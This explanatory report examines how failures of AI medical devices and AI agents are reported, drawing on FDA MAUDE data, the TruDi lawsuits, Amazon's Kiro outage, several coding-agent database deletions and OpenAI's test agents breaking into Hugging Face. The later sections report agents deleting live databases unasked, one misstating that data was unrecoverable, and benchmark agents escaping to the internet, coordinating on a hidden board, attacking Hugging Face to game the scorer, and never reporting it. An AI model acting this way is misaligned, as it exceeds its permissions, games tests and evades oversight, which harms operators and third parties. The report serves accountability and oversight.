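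## AI-enabled medical devices in the FDA's records

Some medical devices already contain AI, so the FDA has received reports of failures that a trained model may have contributed to. These devices do jobs such as marking a suspected tumour on a scan or detecting an irregular heartbeat, which are narrower than the jobs AI agents do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and most agents.

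### Reports from 2015 to 2021

Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia made an early attempt to collect these reports. They looked for devices that use machine learning, in which software learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The FDA did not record which devices used machine learning, so the researchers searched MAUDE for 508 devices drawn from earlier publications, using approval number, manufacturer and product name. They then checked approval documents and marketing material to confirm that each device with a report used machine learning.

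A study of the FDA's records found 266 events involving 25 AI-enabled medical devices between January 2015 and October 2021. Manufacturers reported 241 of the events, hospitals and similar facilities 11, and voluntary reporters 14.

The researchers classed 248 of the 266 events (93%) as device problems and 18 (7%) as use problems, which arose from how people operated the device or what they used it for. The largest group, 218 events (82%), involved problems getting data into the device. In 203 of those, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of ordinary mechanical and electrical failures. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of all the events. Only 25 events (9%) involved an algorithm that produced a wrong result, such as an inaccurate measurement of the urine in a patient's bladder.

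### Does misuse cause more harm?

Use problems were rare, but more than half of them involved harm to a patient:

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problem | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problem | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |
| All events | 43 | 223 | 266 | 16% |

In 23 of the 43 harmful events, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. The others included radiation delivered to the wrong place, misplaced surgical screws and two deaths. An event with a use problem was 4.2 times as likely to involve harm as one with a device problem (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Use problems made up 23% of the harmful events but less than 4% of the harmless ones.

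One explanation is that misuse is more dangerous than malfunction. A scanner that won't start delays an examination, but a working radiotherapy system will carry out a wrong instruction. In one event, two users accidentally altered the planned target, and the machine irradiated tissue outside the intended area.

The other explanation is that harm makes a finding of misuse more likely. An injury may lead to a lawsuit, which gives the manufacturer a reason to look for something the user did wrong. The researchers generally relied on the cause the reporter identified, and the reporter was nearly always the manufacturer.

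The reporting rules could produce the same pattern even if every manufacturer were honest. Because of the exception for user error, MAUDE may contain reports of harmless malfunctions but not of equally harmless use errors.

A small number of missing reports could explain the whole difference. If use problems caused harm only as often as device problems did, in 13% of cases, ten harmful use problems would imply about 75 use problems in total, 65 of them harmless. The study found eight harmless ones, so 57 would have gone unreported across 25 devices and nearly seven years.

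Reports about a consumer heart monitor describe five people who had a heart attack around the time it showed a normal heart rhythm. The manufacturer blamed use error because the monitor's labelling explained that it could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. One of the five wrote that they delayed seeking emergency care because of the reading. The researchers apparently counted only that case as harm, so the other four made up half of the eight use problems counted as harmless. Anyone who misread the monitor in the same way but turned out to be healthy would have had nothing to report.

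The study can't show which explanation is right because the researchers had only the reports. They could not examine the devices, verify the stated causes or count unreported events. In a better test, investigators would review device logs without knowing whether the patient had been hurt. The test would also include harmless errors that manufacturers did not have to report.

Recalls provide some evidence that devices contributed to what reports described as usage problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices using MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). If users alone were at fault, manufacturers would have had less reason to recall the devices. But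 a device with many reports of any kind is more likely both to have a usage problem among them and to be recalled. After adjustment for other problems and device characteristics, the estimated hazard of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with a usage problem (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.7), so the true effect could be very large or nil.

### The TruDi navigation system

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system's software. A Reuters investigation, which appeared in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined the device's record.

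The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the about three years TruDi was on sale before the change. After the change, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

TruDi had about nine times as many reports a year as before, but surgeons may have used it much more often, which MAUDE would not show. Other software changes, duplicate reports and publicity about the injuries could also have raised the count.

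Most of the injuries allegedly happened because TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and both sued in Texas.

The first, Erin Ralph, had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436*. Her lawsuit claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". This could have happened because the screen showed a false position or because he misread a correct one. The second, Donna Fernihough, had her operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the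 new technology. Reuters could not verify either lawsuit's allegations, and some of the evidence is under court protective orders.

The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases cannot separate the effect of the device from the effect of how he used it. Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees by the end of 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Being only a distributor would also limit its duty to report, since distributors only have to keep records. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", a heading that could cover a manufacturer or a distributor. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there was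 "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury.

Integra is right that a report does not establish a cause. But the lack of evidence only weakly supports its position if nobody independent has examined the software and the records of the operations.

The 2023 recall involved 141 systems with software update 2.3.1, which showed the tip of one type of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place on the screen. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and its record does not mention AI. The recall shows that an update to TruDi could misplace an instrument on the screen, but it doesn't explain the two strokes, because both patients were having a procedure that uses a balloon to widen the sinus opening.

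### What would show whether the AI contributed

An investigator would first have to find out what the AI did during each operation. According to Acclarent, TruDi's machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the doctor chooses. Separate software may display the instrument's position. If the displayed position did not depend on the AI, the AI could not have caused an error in it, but it could still have suggested an unsafe path.

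The investigator would then need the software version, the patient's scan, the tracking data from the operation and a recording of the screen. Later scans of the injury could show roughly where the instrument had been. If that differed from the position on the screen, the investigator could run the same scan and tracking data through the last version of the software without AI. If the old version gave the correct position and the new version gave a wrong one, that would be strong evidence that the update was at fault. Turning off only the AI in the new version would test whether the AI was responsible. If both versions were wrong, the fault would more likely lie in the tracking or in how staff had set up the system.

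Whether the AI made TruDi more dangerous in general is a separate question, because even a safer product can injure someone. Answering it would require comparing the number of injuries per operation before and after the update. Using hospitals that installed the update later as a comparison would help rule out other changes that affected all hospitals at once.

### How often AI devices appear in MAUDE

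Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. These figures are only a rough guide to how often AI failed, because a software problem may have nothing to do with the AI, and a report of a missed diagnosis may never mention an algorithm. The FDA also says its list is incomplete.

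These 1,401 reports are about one in 7,000 of all the device reports the FDA receives. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021) found an even smaller share for software sold as a device in its own right, with 215 reports among 5.1 million from 2015 to 2019. The count included only product categories with "software" in the name, so it left out software that the FDA had filed under other categories or that was built into a machine.

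Most AI devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to the 823 devices they studied. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues cautioned that the manufacturers of these two products may simply be more diligent about reporting.

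Few reports could mean that AI devices are safe, that few people use them or that users don't notice their failures. Ren and colleagues' data suggest that reports miss some important problems. Of the 43 AI devices that manufacturers recalled, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or the European notices. In some of those cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault before it hurt anyone. The researchers may also have missed reports that listed a device under a different name.

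### What the report form leaves out

A manufacturer describes an event in its own words and with standard codes. The FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* lists seven sets of codes covering the device problem, the component, the effects on the patient, and the investigation and its conclusion. The codes match those of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators.

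In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked the agency to update its reporting for factors that affect AI models and complained that the reporting variables lacked details on risks specific to AI. The complaint was slightly overstated, because the FDA has a code for causes traced to the training or validation of an AI system. CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*, an entry in a French medical terminology catalogue, gives the FDA's definition, which includes problems with the datasets.

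IMDRF (2026) illustrates these codes with a worked example in which AI software for chest X-rays fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The manufacturer finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The example includes codes for the missed diagnosis, the training problem and the patient's deterioration. It has no code for the fact that the fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions.

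The manufacturer can mention the version in its written description, but researchers cannot reliably search thousands of descriptions for a detail that only some companies include. The date of the event could help them work out which version was running, but it was missing from 32% of the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues examined, compared with 22% for devices in general.

The codes also don't preserve the data that the device received. One of the deaths in the Macquarie study involved an ultrasound scan that didn't show a leaking heart valve. The user had replaced the manufacturer's image settings with their own. To find out whether the user's settings hid the leak, an investigator would need to process the original signals again with the manufacturer's settings.

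At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that only one of the 16 involved a missed rhythm, that nobody had been harmed and that some incidents concerned the display of data and not the AI. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. If the display confused users, the design was partly at fault, but an outsider can't judge that without seeing what the users saw on the screen.

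Even a correct result can mislead if the device presents it badly. Babic and colleagues gave the example of a device that reports a patient's risk as log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the patient is at high risk. Log odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of about 62%, but a busy doctor could easily read it as 50%. The algorithm has not malfunctioned, so the manufacturer might record the mistake as the doctor's error or not report it.

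Some failures cannot be detected from a single case. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device was badly wrong about the group, since about 80 should have been ill. But no individual result proves a malfunction, because each patient was given a 20% chance of being healthy. The same problem arises when a device becomes less accurate because its patients, or the relationship between their symptoms and the disease, have changed since it was trained.

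### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Babic and colleagues proposed that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients received similar results. These updates could reveal gradual declines in performance that don't show up in individual reports, though manufacturers would still be assessing their own products.

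The researchers also suggested an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would improve the evidence about causes, but the FDA might not learn of a danger for months. It would be better to keep the 30-day deadline and add the investigator's findings later, as the rules already allow for other new information.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, without proposing new requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers' groups opposed a separate system for AI, arguing that existing quality rules already require companies to handle complaints and monitor their products. Olympus added that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints, as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing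 controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reported. A second system could duplicate work, but Guidant and Philips also had the relevant complaints on file, and the FDA still did not receive them on time.

The FDA's center for devices published a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026. The center asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. Manufacturers might have to repeat benchmark tests periodically, watch for declining performance and have clinicians review samples of the device's output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asked how manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others should divide this work.

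Repeated tests and sample reviews could catch errors that no patient or doctor had noticed. But to explain a particular injury, an investigator would still need the software version, the input and the output from that day.

The FDA also raised a problem that ordinary devices seldom have. If a manufacturer builds its product on another company's AI model, the product may behave differently after that company updates the model. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect such updates, such as through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. With the developer's permission, a manufacturer could refer to a file when applying to sell a device. The FDA would then have more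 information about the model, but a hospital investigating an injury might not have access to it.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thought that the ideas for monitoring products already on sale might require such powers. She also wrote that the FDA had been reluctant in practice to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for later monitoring. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington expected that formal policy could take several months or years.

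## Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

MAUDE does not cover failures of AI agents outside medicine, so the public learns of them mainly from companies, customers and leaks. One leak concerned an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. A service stopped working after engineers used Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon had launched that July. The *Financial Times* described the outage on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters the next day, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

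### The two accounts

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's report and Amazon's first response to it. For Amazon's side, the table also draws on the company's published reply and a statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
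| Extent | A system that AWS customers use | Only Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' cloud spending, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave an engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
| Part played by AI | Kiro made the decision that led to the outage | A "coincidence"; the cause was "user error, not AI error" |
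| Other incidents | At least one more involving Amazon's AI tools | None that affected AWS |

An environment here means the set of servers, software and settings that a service runs on. Neither side disputes that the outage happened, that an engineer was using Kiro or that the engineer's permissions were too broad. They mainly disagree about whether Kiro's decision was also a cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon, in its published reply, neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

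The two sides also described the severity differently, but both descriptions could be accurate. Thirteen hours is a long outage, but customers' websites don't depend on Cost Explorer, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

The alleged second incident is harder to assess because Amazon has not publicly explained what happened in it or what part an AI tool played. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second event did occur, and Amazon was denying only that it affected AWS. Someone who read only the reply could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

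### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is a good argument that the permissions were a cause, because if the engineer's role had lacked permission to delete the environment, neither Kiro nor a person using that role could have deleted it.

But if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro's choice to delete was also a cause of the outage, because the same permissions would have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a different repair. When a hospital leaves a drug cabinet unlocked, any nurse could take the wrong drug, but an investigator would still ask why one particular nurse did.

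Amazon's argument also leaves out how often engineers and agents would each make the mistake. Suppose engineers with these permissions would wrongly delete a live environment in one repair out of 10,000, and an agent would do so in one out of 500. Either could cause the outage, but over the same number of repairs the agent would cause 20 times as many. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour the agent. To measure the real rates, Amazon would have to run the same repair many times with different tools and permissions.

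A misconfigured role also doesn't explain why nobody stopped the deletion. AWS told CRN that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Someone may have turned these requests off. Or Kiro may have requested authorization and the engineer may have given it, in which case it matters how clearly the request described the consequences. Or Kiro may have failed to request it, which would be a defect in the product. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes the senior employee as saying that engineers "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention", which fits the first possibility best. The transcript would probably show which of these happened, but Amazon's statements do not include it.

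### Which user, and whose error?

The engineer who used Kiro may not have made the error. Engineers do not always set their own permissions, and Amazon did not say who had misconfigured the role. If someone else did, the engineer may have only trusted Kiro with a repair. Setting an agent's permissions is the deployer's job, so "deployer error" would describe Amazon's own explanation better. Amoore made a similar complaint about the device codes that count a hospital's poor maintenance as use error.

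AWS's usual procedures should have caught the problem. According to Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's report, Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but this engineer had broader permissions. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access to live systems without peer review, "AI or not". That supports Amazon's view that access was the problem, but it puts more responsibility on the company than on the individual engineer. Engadget reported that Amazon's management had also set a target for 80% of staff to use Kiro each week and was tracking progress.

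The case is unusual because Amazon was both the vendor and the deployer of Kiro, and the user was an Amazon employee. A device manufacturer that blames a hospital may avoid paying compensation. Amazon could not pass liability to another company by blaming its own engineer, and an AWS customer who lost money would have had the same claim whether the engineer or Kiro was at fault.

The label did protect a product, however, because Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. GeekWire noted that this made stories of AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. Customers who read that an AWS team misconfigured a role can check their own roles and keep using Kiro, but they may reconsider their subscriptions if the deletion of a live system is blamed on Kiro itself. Amazon's explanation may still be true, but this commercial interest is a reason to want evidence for it.

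### The safeguards Amazon added

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards", but its published reply named only one, mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use). This fits the cause Amazon gave, because a second person might notice that a role grants too much access, whether an engineer or an agent will use it.

Peer review would also make sense if Kiro's judgment had been the problem, because it puts another person between the agent and a live system. So the choice of safeguard does not show which account is right. Knowing whether Amazon also changed Kiro itself, for example by making it ask before every deletion regardless of the user's settings, would be more informative, but Amazon did not mention any such change.

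Amazon engineers have since written about limiting what an agent may do in production. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's servers. About 97% of its actions only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. Such controls are sensible for any agent, and they don't show what went wrong in December. But they imply that an agent's actions are a risk to manage, which is hard to reconcile with calling the AI's involvement a coincidence.

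### What the public would have known without the leak

Without the leak, the public would probably never have learned of Kiro's involvement. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Customers in the region might have noticed that Cost Explorer was down, but they could not have seen which tool an Amazon engineer was using.

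Amazon appears to have investigated the outage. It said that it reviews incidents through an established process, "irrespective of customer impact", and that it had learned from this one. Few companies would announce the failure of a cost-tracking tool in one region. But other companies were also giving agents access to live systems and could have used the lesson in December. It became public two months later, during a dispute over a newspaper article.

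A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document for a meeting about the problems listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted those words before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which had seen both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the newspaper's findings and Amazon's response.

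Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also said the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims. The deletion may therefore have been an honest correction of a draft that overstated the role of AI. But Amazon's reply covered outages from a single week, while the draft described a pattern over several months, so the reply does not show that the draft was wrong.

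Amazon also said that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have checked the advice, and somebody should have updated the wiki, but by Amazon's own account the AI tool contributed to the incident.

### If the device rule had applied

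Part 803, the US rule on medical device reporting, does not cover a tool for tracking cloud costs. But suppose a manufacturer's engineers had used an agent to repair the software behind a patient monitor, the agent had deleted the live environment, and a patient had been seriously injured because an alarm never sounded. The manufacturer would have had to report the injury even if it blamed one of its engineers, though it could have denied in the same report that its product was at fault.

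If an employee had learned of the injury in mid-December, the 30-day deadline would have fallen in mid-January, about a month before the *Financial Times* published its article. The manufacturer would presumably have had to review the agent's transcript as part of its investigation.

If the alarm had failed but nobody had been hurt, the manufacturer might have avoided reporting it by using the FDA's exception for user error and giving Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI error". Eligibility for the exception would have depended on whether the agent had performed as intended.

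### Disputes over customers' data

When an agent destroys an outside customer's data, the customer has its own evidence and can publish it. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. It was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway stored its data.

The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and found a token (a digital key) for Railway in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent's command erased the live database in nine seconds. The company's backups appeared to have gone too, and the most recent copy it could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived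 at rental businesses that could not find their bookings.

The founder blamed two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* argued that Cursor's advertised guardrails had failed, and that Railway had let a single command delete live data without confirmation and had given every token far too much access. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answered for Railway that tokens with narrower access did exist, but accepted that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He also wrote that the agent had decided to delete the data without being told to delete anything.

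Railway made a point much like Amazon's, that its system had obeyed the command as it would have obeyed one from any other program. But Railway also treated its own design as part of the problem. It already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, and it extended that delay to commands sent by software. It also recovered the data. PocketOS contributed by keeping a powerful token where the agent could find it, although Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Both sides published the deletion command, so outsiders could check at least that part of the story, which nobody outside Amazon has been able to do for Kiro.

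Crane also relied on what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weaker evidence than the command, because the agent wrote it afterwards, when asked to explain the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live data and told him he could not restore it, but he was able to restore it himself.

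Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not blame the customer. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. In another case, the customer blamed himself. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, erased a website run by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, including years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the software to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data with help from AWS, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when the article appeared. Grigorev had no product to protect, so his account of his own mistake is credible, but it doesn't settle whether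 the agent should have detected that the system was live.

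## OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion, so OpenAI was never the only source on it, whereas Amazon was largely the only source on the Kiro outage. OpenAI eventually published a long report and let outside researchers examine part of the evidence.

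The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI built the models and ran the test, so it was both vendor and deployer.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

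| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
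| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

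Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know about the damage. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the companies connected what each knew when OpenAI's investigators found some credentials and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, only to learn that Hugging Face had already done so.

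OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. But Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so it would probably have traced the attack soon anyway. An attempt to conceal the attack would very likely have failed, so OpenAI's prompt disclosure is weak evidence of what it would do about a failure that nobody else could trace.

### When would a duty to report have started?

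If OpenAI had been required to report within a few days of learning that its agents had harmed another company, the period would have started on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI would have met that deadline easily. A company that monitors its agents poorly learns of harm later, so such a rule gives it more time to report.

The device rule, Part 803, is stricter, because the 30-day reporting period starts when any employee learns of a reportable event, and the rule also covers dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. Under an equivalent rule for agents, the period could have started in late May, when a team saw agents reach the internet without permission. It would have ended around 25 June, more than two weeks before the breach.

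Even that rule depends on someone recognising the danger. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw what the agents were doing and advised that the test could continue. If those staff had also been responsible for reporting, they would probably not have filed a report.

The 27 June alert is easy to miss in OpenAI's account. It appears in the body of the technical report, but not in the table of key events at the end or in the timeline in OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both the table and the timeline include the 19 July alert, which led OpenAI to discover the breach.

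OpenAI wrote that staff had noticed the message board twice before the July outage, but that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating. The company accepted that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but did not explain why the information never reached those leaders. It said it was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings.

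### How the explanation changed

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. It described the main model as "pre-release". A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

The outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reached a different view of the motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

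The evidence for this ranking of motives is suggestive but not strong. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model found interest in the scorer in 97 agents and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

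OpenAI's two documents of 26 August also differ in emphasis. In the technical report, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In the summary, it added that many agents had already had the correct answer for days and were trying to pass a check that OpenAI's scorer did not run.

An early explanation can be wrong without being dishonest. The medical device rules allow for this through supplementary reports. OpenAI was wrong to write "all evidence" one day after connecting its agents to the attack.

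Other companies pressed OpenAI for details. On 24 July it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). Five days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the detail the two companies had provided. OpenAI's full report came 36 days after its first statement. The delay is weak evidence of reluctance, because OpenAI had helped with Hugging Face's report and was reviewing millions of its own models' training and test runs.

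### What each report adds

| Report | Length | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, late July | 23 pages | Evidence from the victim's own systems, including code |
| OpenAI, 26 August | 38 pages | The earlier warnings, OpenAI's response, the causes it identified and its planned fixes |
| METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | 91 pages | How the agents cooperated, why they joined the attack and how reliable their records are |

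Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the outside study with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

They also looked for agents that had considered telling a human about the attack. They found between three and six, none of which did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. OpenAI therefore could not count on the agents to report the failure, even though many had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

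In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt, the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer her question about the omission. The prompt matters because it would help show whether OpenAI had set clear limits. Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw in the target software, and warned that it would fail if it used another method. But they did not publish the full text either.

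Forlini also noted that OpenAI's technical report contained no code and none of the agents' messages that staff had shown at a security conference. The report does quote one short message from May, and the summary quotes several more. The missing code matters little to most readers, because Hugging Face had published some of its own. The report also does not explain why the warnings in May and June did not reach OpenAI's leaders, which is a more serious omission because no outsider has published a study of that question.

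### How independent was the outside study?

The METR and Redwood study was not fully independent, because OpenAI set some of its limits and could remove material from it.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that the researchers saw were from 7 July or later. The period excluded the first warnings in May and the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

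The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is sensible, but it is also the most likely to shift some of the blame to people outside OpenAI, since other researchers designed ExploitGym. The agreement left out several broader questions METR had proposed, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training.

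OpenAI at first planned for the researchers to spend two days at its offices. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra time greatly improved the study. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced messages back to the agents that had written them, they realised that much of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the original set covered about 30% of the activity.

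For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. It chose these with a simple search that the researchers could inspect. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July. The researchers discovered only on this visit that some transcripts contained false entries. If OpenAI had ended their access after the second visit, they would have published a less complete study without that finding.

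The researchers could not run experiments on the main model. OpenAI said it had also barred its own researchers from accessing it.

The researchers could freely describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Over several drafts, it commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well as facts. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers have to take their word for this, although a false statement would have put their reputations at risk.

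#### An OpenAI model as the analyst

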